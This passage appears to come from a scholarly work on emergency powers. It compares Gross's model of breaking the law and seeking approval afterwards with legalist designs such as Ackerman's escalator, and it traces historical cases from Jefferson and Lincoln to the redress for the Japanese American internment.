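### Why an uncertain verdict might restrain

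Gross relies heavily on the fact that the officers cannot know whether approval will come. Someone who may go to prison for ordering torture has a reason to ask whether it is necessary. Having to explain the order later may also rule out some options at the start. The risk grows with the importance of the rule, but officers can still act when the stakes are high enough.

Uncertainty alone is not enough, as some invented figures show. Suppose an official whom the public rejects serves ten years in prison, and the public approves nine in ten breaches when the emergency was real but only two in ten when it was a false alarm. His expected sentence is then one year for a real emergency and eight years for a false one. On the earlier figures for false alarms, an official who acts on one adviser's word has an 8 per cent chance of facing a real emergency, so he should expect about 7.4 years. If he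 waits until three independent advisers agree, that chance rises to 88 per cent and his expected sentence falls to about 1.8 years, which gives him a strong reason to check.

But if the public approves nine in ten breaches of either kind, his expected penalty is one year however careless he is. The verdict in a real emergency is as uncertain as before, but it no longer gives him a reason to look for better evidence.

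### Locke and Jefferson

The idea that rulers may act outside the law is much older than Gross's procedure. In the late seventeenth century, John Locke called it *prerogative*, the power of "doing publick good without a Rule". He thought legislatures were too slow for some emergencies and could not foresee them all. On Gross's reading, Locke's people consent to prerogative in advance and give the ruler the benefit of the doubt, and their only remedy if he abuses it is revolt. Locke worried that worse rulers could cite what their good predecessors had done, and he repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to their people's liberties.

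Gross keeps Locke's power but moves the consent to after the act. Thomas Jefferson had already done something similar when he bought Louisiana in 1803, believing that the constitution gave the federal government no power to acquire it. He compared himself to a guardian who makes a good but unauthorised purchase for a child and must tell him later, "you may disavow me". Gross notes that Jefferson wrote this in a private letter, so he did not make the public admission that Gross's theory requires. Jefferson was more open a few years later, after a British warship attacked the American ship *Chesapeake* while Congress was away. He bought munitions with money that Congress had not granted, then told Congress, which approved.

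Jefferson stated the general principle in an 1810 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*. He calls obedience to written law a high duty but not the highest, since a country that perished through obedience would lose its laws as well. He says officials with great responsibilities must sometimes break the law at their own risk, but he excludes those with "petty duties", who have time to follow it and little at stake.

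Not all of Jefferson's examples suit the principle. George Washington needed to fire on a citizen's house when enemy troops were shooting from it. But Jefferson also imagines a president who can buy the Floridas at a reasonable price three weeks before Congress meets. The president should wait if Congress will probably approve the money in time. If he foresees that an opponent will drag out the debate until the chance has gone, Jefferson thinks he should buy at once and trust in the country's justice. The purchase would secure a good bargain rather than prevent a disaster. Worse, Jefferson treats expected opposition in the legislature as a reason to go around it.

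Jefferson also defends General James Wilkinson, who arrested suspected members of Aaron Burr's conspiracy in New Orleans and sent them away, although the law entitled them to a trial in the territory. Wilkinson expected a British fleet and an armed band led by Burr. Officials in Washington knew that no fleet was coming and that Burr's band had already collapsed. Jefferson insists that citizens must judge an officer by what he knew at the time. That is fair to an honest officer, but citizens usually have to rely mainly on his own account of what he knew. Wilkinson was a poor witness, since documents that came to light after his death showed that Spain had been paying him.

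### Lincoln's message to Congress

Abraham Lincoln faced a rebellion in April 1861 while Congress was not in session. He called out 75,000 militia and blockaded Southern ports, then called for three-year volunteers and enlarged the regular army and navy. He also let his commanding general suspend *habeas corpus*, a prisoner's right to have a court examine his detention.

Lincoln, in *July 4th Message to Congress*, explained these measures to the legislators when they met. He thought the militia call and the blockade were legal. He had ordered the larger forces, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public seemed to demand them and he trusted Congress to ratify them. He added that Congress could have authorised everything he had done. On habeas corpus, he asked whether the government should "go to pieces" to avoid breaking a single law. But he denied breaking one, since the constitution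 permits suspension in a rebellion and does not say who may order it.

On 6 August 1861 Congress ratified Lincoln's actions concerning the army, navy and militia. In 1863 it passed a law on habeas corpus that gave officials broader immunity, which the Supreme Court later upheld.

Lincoln is often cited as a model of candour, and his message comes close to Gross's procedure. However, he admitted possible illegality only where he had taken over a power belonging to Congress. He argued that he had acted lawfully in imprisoning people without a court hearing, although those prisoners were the ones with a complaint like that of Walzer's rebel leader.

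In an 1864 letter, Lincoln went further and suggested that otherwise unconstitutional measures "might become lawful" if they were indispensable to saving the nation. Gross observes that later presidents have mostly taken this view and claimed emergency powers under the constitution itself. This is a problem for his model, because a president who can find a lawyer to call the act legal has little reason to admit breaking the law and ask for mercy.

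### Acts of Indemnity in Britain

The English jurist A. V. Dicey, writing in the 1880s, described an Act of Indemnity as a statute that either makes past illegal acts legal or frees people from liability for them. He thought ministers facing an invasion or uprising might have to break the law and rely on Parliament to protect them later. Because Parliament was supreme, it could legalise their illegal acts.

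For Gross, the difference between Dicey's two kinds of indemnity matters a lot. Freeing a minister from liability leaves the rule as it was, but declaring his act legal brings it within the law, so the next minister can cite it. Indemnity can also become routine. For about a century before 1828, Parliament passed indemnity acts almost every year for Protestant Dissenters who had taken public office without meeting the religious tests. Few would regret those acts, which relieved people from unjust laws, but someone who can count on next year's indemnity in effect has permission.

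### Captain Little and the private bills

Officials in the early United States faced greater personal risk. Donahue (2025) describes a "law of officers", inherited from English and colonial practice, that made officers personally liable for carrying out their legal duties.

During a period of hostilities with France, an act of Congress allowed the president to order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order told naval commanders to seize ships sailing to *or from* them. Captain George Little took part in capturing the *Flying Fish*, a Danish-flagged ship that had left a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that he had to pay damages. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that he had first leaned towards excusing an officer who obeyed instructions, but concluded that the president's order could not legalise what would otherwise have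 been "a plain trespass".

Little then turned to Congress, which repaid his damages, interest and charges in January 1807 through a private bill, a law for the benefit of a particular person. Congress handled so many private claims of all kinds that by 1832 it was setting aside Fridays and Saturdays for them.

The arrangement combined several things that the German and Israeli ones did not. The ship's owners obtained a clear ruling that the capture was illegal and were paid. The captain was not ruined for obeying the president, and the treasury bore the final cost. Congress had to look at the case before it spent the money.

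Gross says that repayment was "by no means a foregone conclusion" and that Little therefore ran a real risk. Pfander and Hunt (2010), in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, studied officers' petitions to Congress and found "relatively routine indemnification". If they are right, a well-informed captain would have worried mainly about delay, but Gross's argument depends on a greater risk than that. A system in which Congress usually pays may still treat victims well, but it deters officers much less.

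Some officers waited a long time for approval. In 1815, General Andrew Jackson jailed a federal judge in New Orleans for issuing a writ of habeas corpus. The judge later fined him $1,000 for contempt, and President Madison refused to ratify Jackson's actions. Jackson paid the fine himself, and Congress refunded it with interest twenty-nine years later. Voters had forgiven him long before then, electing him to two terms as president.

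Little's case also differs from Gross's model, in which an official knowingly breaks the law in a crisis and then confesses. Little followed an order, and the case became public because the ship's side sued. President Adams, who gave the illegal order, paid nothing. The equivalent in the colonial capital would be suing the interrogator but not the leader.

In the United States today, qualified immunity makes an official liable only if he violated a "clearly established" right. Pfander and Hunt point out that courts often avoid deciding whether the act was legal at all, so the victim does not get even a ruling. *Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition* adds that plaintiffs lose the chance to develop the full story of their grievance. Gross compares his model to *Bivens* (1971), which allowed people to sue federal officers for violating the Constitution, but he concedes that few of these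 suits succeed and that the government almost always pays.

### Does it give up on law?

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher, argues that Gross gives up on legality when people most need it. He reasons that an official's authority comes from the law, so one who steps outside it has weapons and subordinates but no authority. He also thinks that Gross concedes too much to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who wrote that no norm is "applicable to chaos". Dyzenhaus wants legislatures, judges and specialised tribunals to work together to keep emergency decisions under legal control, even where the ordinary courts cannot do it alone.

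Gross quotes the same line from Schmitt and denies that it follows from his model. An official who admits to breaking a rule accepts that the rule still applies to him, whereas a law stretched to permit torture no longer protects anyone from it. Gross is right that his official remains subject to the law. The courts can still try the officers who tortured the bomber, and most of the forms of approval Gross lists are legal acts by legislatures, prosecutors, juries or presidents.

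Dyzenhaus's objection is more convincing when applied to the start of the procedure. Gross tells officials in advance that breaking the law may be the right thing to do, but doesn't say when. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1928 that a government that breaks the law "breeds contempt for law". Officials who get away with it once may claim that the emergency has not ended, or that a new one is coming. Gross relies on officials' unease about acting illegally to restrain them, but he expects this unease to be greatest where people have long respected the constitution, so his model is less safe in other countries.

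### Secrets, majorities and luck

Gross accepts in a footnote that an official might decide that the emergency also overrides the duty of candour. Someone prepared to torture a prisoner is unlikely to hesitate to hide it, and may sincerely believe that publicity would help the enemy. Gross can correctly say that a secret breach is not an instance of his model, but that doesn't help the prisoner. The owners of the *Flying Fish* could go to court, but a man in a secret jail may have nobody who knows where he is.

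Even when the facts come out, the people who judge the breach are often the ones who benefited from it. Gross quotes the legal scholar Henry Monaghan, who wrote that the political process "almost invariably will sustain popular presidential conduct" even when it sacrifices a minority. In *Misguided Response*, Gross discusses David Cole's complaint that Americans were trading the rights of non-citizens for their own security. Gross connects this with the belief that emergency measures can be kept separate from ordinary law, which makes them easier to tolerate. His argument may persuade citizens that harsh measures will one day reach them, but it gives them no reason to care if the measures never do.

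He answers the charge that a majority could approve anything by saying that liberty must live in people's hearts, because no constitution can save it otherwise. He considers limiting what the public may ratify, for example to protect minorities, but finds this inconsistent with leaving the decision to the people. This is the weakest part of his defence, because a majority can value its own liberty highly and still approve the detention of people it fears. Voters re-elected Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, two years after he authorised the removal of Japanese Americans. That election was mostly about other things, which is also why an election victory should not be read as public approval of a particular act.

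The result of the breach also influences the judgement. The public will probably thank the colonial leader if his order leads the police to the bombs, but the same order on the same evidence may end his career if the prisoner knew nothing. Jefferson's rule and Walzer's view of guilt would both treat the two cases alike, but neither is easy to follow once the newspapers have listed the survivors or victims. When nothing explodes, the leader can say that the torture prevented an attack, and often nobody will be able to check. The prospect of being judged by results will also do little to restrain an overconfident leader, because he expects to succeed.

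### When it would restrain anyone

The model can work only if officials do not control whether the breach becomes public. Victims need lawyers and access to a court, and journalists or inspectors must be able to report what they find. A court must also rule on whether the act was illegal, even if the legislature later pays. The person who gave the order must be liable, and must remain liable if the public does nothing.

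Whoever decides on approval should examine what the official knew when he acted and whether he looked for alternatives. They should also hear from the victims and have a record of sometimes refusing approval. Otherwise, an official would be right to treat the confession as a formality.

Little's case met several of these conditions, because he could not keep the capture secret and the court ruled against him before Congress paid. The leader in the colonial capital would be much less constrained. Voters at home would decide whether to forgive him, and the prisoner would have no vote.

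## Emergency powers written into law beforehand

Under Gross's model, an official breaks the law in a crisis and then asks for approval. The rival design is meant to make the breach unnecessary by specifying in advance, in a constitution or statute, who may declare an emergency, what extra powers follow, and when they end. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* calls supporters of this design "legalists" and people who, like Gross, would respond to a grave crisis outside the law "extralegalists".

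Legalists have two main models, which *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) calls neo-Roman and legislative. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution provides for a temporary ruler or government with special powers. In the legislative model, parliament gives the executive temporary special powers by ordinary statute, monitors their use, and extends or withdraws them.

### The Roman dictatorship

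In a crisis, the Roman Senate could propose that the consuls, the Republic's two chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so both consuls had a reason to resist unless the danger was real. A dictator held vast military and police powers for a nonrenewable term of at most six months. He depended on the Senate for money and had no authority to start an offensive war.

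In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) counts about ninety Roman dictators over three hundred years, none of whom stayed past the six-month limit. The limit worked in a city whose aristocrats took turns in office and could check each other. Sulla and Julius Caesar, backed by armies, later took the title without the limit.

Ackerman does not want to copy the Romans, because a country with a leader like Churchill should not replace him just when it needs him. But Ackerman shares the Romans' worry that people who gain power from emergencies will declare too many of them.

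### Ackerman's design

Ackerman wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and expected more like them. He thought they would cause panic without threatening the survival of Western democracies, and that during the panic politicians would pass repressive laws and never repeal them. His emergency regime is meant to reassure the public and prevent a second strike. Its main power is to detain people on suspicion, without the evidence the law normally requires.

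Under Ackerman's proposal, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, and for at most two if it was not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Another two months would need 60 per cent of the votes, the next two 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. So in a chamber of 100, any 21 members could block any further extension after roughly half a year. Ackerman calls these rising thresholds the "supermajoritarian escalator". He thinks a president who will soon need his opponents' votes will use his powers more carefully, and that legislators who have already voted for the emergency twice can oppose it without looking weak.

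The same pressure would tempt the president to hide his mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, another opposition-led committee would investigate and publish a report within a year.

Ackerman would allow a state of emergency only after an actual attack that kills many civilians and threatens to recur. He rejects the looser test of a "clear and present danger" because security services always describe threats as serious and keep the supporting reports secret. His requirement is a good defence against false alarms, but it is useless when the first strike is the catastrophe. The leader in the colonial capital could declare an emergency because the bombing campaign has begun, but a government that learned of a first bomb before it exploded could not, however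 large the bomb. Ackerman accepts this because he thinks ordinary policing can cope until an attack happens. He also wants separate rules for different kinds of emergency, and grants that a threat to a nation's existence may call for wider powers.

He also considers epidemics and natural disasters separately. A government that quarantines a town has no reason to see its inhabitants as enemies, so he expects officials to show them more sympathy than they would show suspected terrorists.

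Throughout the emergency, the government could not censor the press or change the basic laws on the legislature, the courts and the executive, and judges would protect detainees' rights to decent treatment. But Ackerman puts more trust in votes than in lists of forbidden acts, since "lawyers are cheap" and a president can always find one to stretch the wording. A lost vote is harder to reinterpret. If a president needs 80 votes and gets 75, a court needs no complicated reasoning to rule that the vote failed.

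Ackerman's design would let 21 legislators end an emergency while the danger was still real, or demand favours for their support. He thinks they would not dare if terrorists kept striking. Poland's constitution is stricter in one respect, since it allows an emergency of ninety days and only one extension, of sixty. Ackerman thinks such a limit invites officials to break the law if the danger lasts longer. South Africa comes closest to his design, requiring a simple majority at first and 60 per cent for later extensions. But the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, enough to extend an emergency without other parties' votes.

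Ackerman says that Gross leaves the country to choose between "legally normalized oppression or a lawless police state". Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrust this whole line of argument, including the idea that a country in grave danger may set its constitution aside. Ackerman replies to people who would protect every right at all times that frightened voters will applaud politicians who ignore them. This prediction about voters does not show that the detentions are just.

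### Who still has a complaint when the act is lawful

Suppose the police detain an innocent woman for seven weeks under such a law. Nobody has committed a crime or needs an indemnity, but someone may still have wronged her. On Eggert's account, a right survives unless its holder has waived or forfeited it, and this woman has done neither. Parliament can exempt officials from punishment for detaining her, but it cannot waive her right for her.

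Ackerman's scheme addresses part of the moral remainder, though he does not use the language of dirty hands. He proposes compensating every innocent detainee. The security services would pay all detainees promptly from their own budgets, which would give them a reason to find out quickly whom they had detained by mistake. They would then try to recover the money from anyone a court later convicted. Ackerman points out that the American government must pay the market price for a strip of land it takes for a road, but that courts have not read the constitution as requiring any compensation for an innocent person who loses years in prison.

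The payment resembles the $500 that the owner of the *Reynolds* paid for damage to the dock. It compensates the woman for bearing a burden on everyone's behalf, and officials can make it without admitting that they wronged her. That admission might come from the public inquiry.

Legality also changes who shares the responsibility. Kirby's rogue commissioner could keep the public's hands clean because he exceeded his authority. Officials who use an emergency power act within their authority, and the legislators who voted for the power knew what it was for. If citizens are answerable for what they authorise, advance permission makes them more answerable than they would be for a crime an official committed in secret.

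### Torture warrants

The hardest test for the legalist is an act much worse than detention, such as torture. In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz proposed letting American judges issue torture warrants in ticking-bomb cases. The suspect would receive immunity, so prosecutors could not use what he said against him. Interrogators could then cause great pain without lasting injury, for instance by pushing sterilised needles under his nails.

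Dershowitz says he opposes torture, but he predicts that any government would use it to stop a mass attack, whatever the law said. If so, he argues, the choice is between torture that officials hide and torture for which a named judge has to answer. He expects a warrant requirement to reduce torture, because officers would have to put their reasons in writing and some judges would refuse.

The judge Richard Posner accepted that torture might be justified in an extreme case but opposed warrants for it. He thought that once rules permitted torture in defined circumstances, officials would test the limits of those rules, so he preferred to keep the ban and rely on nobody enforcing it in a true catastrophe. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued that an interrogator who was certain of saving a city would act without a warrant and face trial, so he does not need legal reassurance. The political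 theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain, writing about dirty hands, also thought an official might have to use force on a prisoner in an extreme case, but she wanted him to break the rule in doing so and bear the guilt.

Nobody has tested whether warrants would reduce torture. The nearest American comparison, the secret court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents, gives Dershowitz little support. It granted virtually every application in its first two decades, although he could reply that officials do not submit weak ones. A judge would also have perhaps an hour to decide and would hear only the police's side, so she would be a poor independent check against false alarms.

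Even if Dershowitz is right that warrants would reduce the amount of torture, they would weaken the prisoner's legal position. Under a ban, a man whom officers torture by mistake can call them criminals, and a court may agree, but a valid warrant would make what they did to him legal. Dershowitz could reply, often correctly, that a prisoner tortured in secret has no remedy either. That is as much an argument for opening interrogation rooms to inspection as for warrants.

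### Hijacked aircraft in Germany

In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank before landing safely. Two years later, in response to this incident and the September 11 attacks, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it.

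The Federal Constitutional Court struck the power down on 15 February 2006. It held that shooting down a plane with innocent people aboard would treat them as objects used merely to save others, violating their right to life and their human dignity. It also held that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such cases. The court relaxed this second holding in 2012, but not the ruling on dignity.

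Supporters of the law argued that the passengers would die anyway, and that shooting down the plane would save people on the ground. This is a serious argument, because the passengers would lose only minutes of life, whereas a prisoner under torture loses much that he would otherwise have kept. The court answered that the constitution protects every life equally, however short it will be. It also doubted that a minister could know enough to decide. Contact with a hijacked plane is poor, the passengers may be about to overpower the hijackers, and a government that waits for certainty will probably shoot too late. The second answer is stronger for anyone who is not already an absolutist about dignity, but it would not apply if the facts were clear.

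The judges said expressly that they were not deciding how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give it, relying on an emergency beyond the written law. A minister who did this would be in almost exactly the position of Walzer's leader, which suggests that absolute limits in a legal system cannot remove the problem of dirty hands and can only determine which acts raise it.

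In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, a fighter pilot stands trial for shooting down an airliner to save a full stadium, and the audience decides the verdict. When German television broadcast a film of it in 2016, about 87 per cent of the viewers who voted acquitted him. The playwright had given those viewers the facts, and they did not have to face the passengers' families.

### The American National Emergencies Act

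Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control emergencies, after finding that some had been in force for decades. The act does not define an emergency, and the president can declare one alone. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which he can do indefinitely. Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes need the president's signature, so Congress now needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. Under Ackerman's escalator, by contrast, an emergency would end unless increasingly large majorities voted to continue it.

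When President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border on 15 February 2019, about thirty others were already in force. Weitzman (2021) quotes the proclamation's claim of a "border security and humanitarian crisis". Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) explains that he wanted money for a wall. Both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. By 2025 more than forty emergencies were in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it.

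Most of these emergencies authorise economic sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, so a forty-year-old emergency does not mean that soldiers have been on the streets all that time. Still, the numbers show that yearly renewal is a weak limit when the person who holds the power also signs the renewal.

### Which constitutions produce more emergencies

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2024) report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* that nine in ten countries have emergency clauses. In 2017, the head of state could declare an emergency in 81 per cent of those countries, up from 59 per cent in 1950. Another body had to approve the declaration in 56 per cent. In a wider survey of constitutions, only about 36 per cent set a time limit and required the legislature's consent to extend it.

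They also scored 351 past and present constitutions from 0 to 1 on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, which suggests that a carefully written constitution does not ensure that a government will act with restraint. The index covers only constitutions, so it misses emergency powers granted by ordinary statutes.

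*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) covers 1985 to 2014, when at least 137 countries declared at least one emergency. It found that countries without emergency clauses declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. This is a simple comparison, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

Their further analysis separates natural disasters from political turmoil. Where declaring an emergency is easier, governments declare more emergencies after disasters, but not more during turmoil. This is a problem for legalists, because governments are most likely to imprison their opponents during turmoil. A government that feels threatened may declare an emergency however politically difficult the procedure makes it. Easier declaration still seems to affect what follows, since Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, link it to greater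 damage to basic rights. They also suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

Governments also break the emergency rules themselves. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because impatient governments skip steps when the procedure is longer.

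The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency over Covid. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were now substantially more likely in democracies. More permissive emergency clauses and, surprisingly, a better rule of law also raised the risk. Democratic governments that had rarely used these powers may not have known the rules well, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that established democracies will follow them.

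*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) used data from 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. It found that states of emergency generally led to substantially more repression, and that countries already under one were more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks. The second result may only mean that governments declare emergencies during ongoing terrorist campaigns, but it does not support the idea that the extra powers make countries safer.

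### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2019) examined whether emergencies endanger democracy. They used the Varieties of Democracy data, in which more than 3,000 experts rate countries, to identify 54 cases of serious decline or breakdown. They combined these with records of declared emergencies in sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, they concluded that a democracy is 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their revised paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75 per cent.

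This is an increase in a small risk. If 2 in 100 democracies began to decline in an ordinary year, for example, a 75 per cent increase would raise that to 3.5 in 100, so most emergencies would still end without lasting harm. But Lührmann and Rooney, writing for Good Authority, report that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy.

The figures cannot show that the emergencies caused the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a disease and also make it worse. A country on the edge of a coup is more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose its democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly through a growing repressive state apparatus and populist politics, and less through emergency powers.

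Turkey shows how an emergency can do the damage directly. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency and ruled by decree. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Turkey's constitution required parliament to approve each extension, and a simple majority did so seven times. Erdoğan's party and its nationalist ally held about 65 per cent of the seats, so Ackerman's 70 per cent threshold would have given the other parties a veto. That veto might not have been enough, because Ackerman's escalator only works while the minority is free to vote, and the police arrested several opposition members of parliament that November.

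Counts of declared emergencies also miss governments that rule by decree without declaring one. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government under Narendra Modi used formal emergency powers in states governed by the opposition, and also issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Stricter rules for declared emergencies could push more governments to rule by decree without a declaration.

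### American states after Covid

Several American states rewrote their emergency laws after governors had closed businesses and restricted movement for months. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and the legislature repealed it the next year. A later statute, still in force, requires the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days.

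Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June 2020 to end the governor's emergency, but the state's highest court ruled that he could veto the resolution. Voters amended the constitution in May 2021, so a declaration now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's consent. The Kentucky and Ohio legislatures also limited emergency powers, overriding their governors' vetoes. The National Emergencies Act still has the defect that Pennsylvania fixed, since the president can veto a resolution ending an emergency.

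The libertarian Cato Institute complains that these reforms were needlessly partisan because they came after the powers had been used. It wants legislatures to decide in advance what findings justify a declaration, to let it lapse within about two weeks unless they approve it, and to list which powers apply to which kind of emergency. A short limit can be harmful in a long epidemic, because a legislature hostile to the governor can end measures that are still saving lives. Executives did still face checks during the pandemic. *The Bound Executive* (2021) uses evidence from 2020 to question the common view that checks and balances disappear in a crisis, and the Michigan ruling came while the disease was still spreading.

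### The two designs compared

The comparison below takes each design as it is likely to work in practice.

| | Power granted in advance | Extra-legal action with later approval |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The declaration is normally public, but officials may hide how they use the power. Ackerman would give the opposition all documents. | Depends on a confession, a leak or a lawsuit. |
| Abuse | Leaders risk little personally and can renew emergencies out of habit. Rising majorities would help if the opposition remains free. | Personal liability deters officials, unless the public forgives everything or never finds out. |
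| Speed | Fast if the executive can declare alone, but only for dangers that the law covers. | Fast for any danger, although a cautious official may hesitate. |
| Precedent | Each lawful use makes the next one easier to defend. | The legal ban survives, but a forgiven breach is still a political precedent. |
| Victims' claims | The victim usually cannot sue over a lawful act, so payment depends on what the law provides. | The victim can ask a court to rule the act illegal, though an indemnity may block damages. |

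## Repairing wrongs done in declared emergencies

An innocent woman jailed for seven weeks loses the same seven weeks whether the official who detained her broke the law or used a power parliament had granted. *Redress* is what the state does for her afterwards. For redress to be complete, the state must find out what happened, admit that it wronged her, compensate her, clear her name and records, and change the rules that allowed her detention.

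Repairing a wrong takes five steps, and each can fail: investigation, admission, compensation, clearing the victims' records, and changing the rules. If the responsible department investigates itself, the public may learn only what the department chooses to release. An admission means little if it is vague or comes from somebody who cannot speak for the state. Compensation has to arrive while the victims are alive. A conviction or watch-list entry stands until a court or agency removes it, and a new rule is useless if the next government can ignore it. The United States eventually completed all five steps for the Japanese Americans it imprisoned in 1942, but this took more than forty years.

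### The removal of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone from areas it designated. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, without examining any individual's case. Families took what they could carry to racetracks and fairgrounds, and later to barracks behind barbed wire.

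General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, claimed military necessity. He counted more than 112,000 "potential enemies" there but had no sabotage to report. He wrote that its absence was a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. By this reasoning, nothing Japanese Americans did could have shown that the alarm was false.

Congress first offered compensation through a 1948 law that let people claim for lost property, but not for lost income or suffering. Claimants had to provide elaborate proof, even though they had left their homes in a hurry, and the law encouraged them to settle for less than they had lost. The government paid about $37 million and admitted no wrongdoing, as if a legitimate military operation had damaged some property.

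In 1980, Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which searched government files and heard more than 750 witnesses in 20 days of hearings. Its unanimous report of February 1983, *Personal Justice Denied*, found no military necessity for the internment. The Federal Communications Commission had investigated DeWitt's reports of signals to enemy submarines and confirmed none of them. The report attributed the internment to "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

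The commission also found that the War Department's leaders had concluded by spring 1943 that nothing justified excluding loyal citizens any longer. They kept this opinion from the public, and Roosevelt did not end the exclusion until after the November 1944 election. In *Personal Justice Denied*, the commission called it an "inescapable conclusion" that he delayed for political reasons.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, later wrote that the removal of Japanese Americans had been "a personal injustice" to loyal citizens, although he still thought it a legitimate use of the war powers. This is close to what Walzer wants a leader to say. But the emergency was imaginary. Stimson also stopped believing in the exclusion about a year before he raised the matter in Cabinet, and he let it continue in the meantime. Anyone who took his word that the removal was justified would have mistaken an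 ordinary injustice for a tragic choice, so an official's confession of dirty hands cannot replace an investigation.

### Three convictions

Fred Korematsu, Gordon Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui had disobeyed the wartime orders, and the Supreme Court had upheld their convictions. Kutay (2021) recounts in *Suppressed incarceration evidence published* that the historian Peter Irons found archival evidence that the government had hidden information from the courts. He persuaded the three men to use *coram nobis*, a rare procedure that lets a court correct a fundamental error in a conviction long after the sentence is over.

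The government asked the court to cancel Korematsu's conviction and drop the charge without deciding whether anyone had misled the Supreme Court. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused and granted Korematsu's own petition instead (*Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction*, 1984). She found substantial support for the claim that the government had "deliberately omitted relevant information", including reports that contradicted DeWitt, although nobody could say how the Supreme Court would have ruled if it had seen them.

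Yasui's judge accepted the same offer in January 1984. He cancelled the conviction and made no findings. Yasui appealed because he wanted a ruling on what the government had done, but he died in 1986 without any court finding that it had wronged him.

In *Hirabayashi v. United States*, Voorhees (1986) cancelled Hirabayashi's conviction for failing to report for removal, and an appeals court cancelled his curfew conviction the next year. The evidence included an early version of DeWitt's official report, in which he said that nobody could reliably separate the loyal from the disloyal, however much time they had. The War Department had this changed to a claim that there had been too little time, and officials burned copies of the original. Walzer's exception requires a danger so close that leaders have no alternative, and officials had altered the evidence on that point.

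These rulings cleared the men but could not overturn the Supreme Court's decisions. As Immigration History points out, the principle of "military necessity" survived. The commission had written in 1983 that *Korematsu* "lies overruled in the court of history". Chief Justice John Roberts used almost the same phrase in 2018, when the Court disowned the decision in a ruling that upheld President Trump's restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the Court of repeating the mistake.

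### An apology and $20,000

In *Personal Justice Denied Part 2* (1983), the commission estimated the victims' uncompensated losses at $810 million to $2 billion in 1983 dollars. It did not propose to reimburse individual losses, but recommended a national apology, pardons, an education fund and an equal payment of $20,000 to each survivor. Some people thought putting any price on the camps would belittle what had happened there. Daniel Lungren, a congressman on the commission, opposed the payments. William Marutani, its only Japanese American member, supported them but renounced his own.

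An equal payment is unfair in one way, since a farmer who lost his land received the same amount as someone who had been a baby in the camps. But claimants did not need receipts, a requirement that had been the flaw in the 1948 law, and everyone in the camps had lost their liberty.

Most of this plan became law on 10 August 1988. *Public Law 100-383* (1988), whose first part is the Civil Liberties Act, repeated the commission's findings about prejudice and hysteria, and Congress apologised "on behalf of the Nation". The Attorney General had to find the survivors in government records, without making them apply, and pay the oldest first. Congress only "requested" that the Attorney General review convictions and that the president consider pardons.

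Under the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, anyone who took the money gave up all claims against the United States over the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. Anyone who did not refuse in writing within eighteen months of being notified counted as having accepted. Most people gave up little in practice, because a class action for damages was already failing after judges held that it came too late. But the government still set the conditions under which its victims could receive what it owed them.

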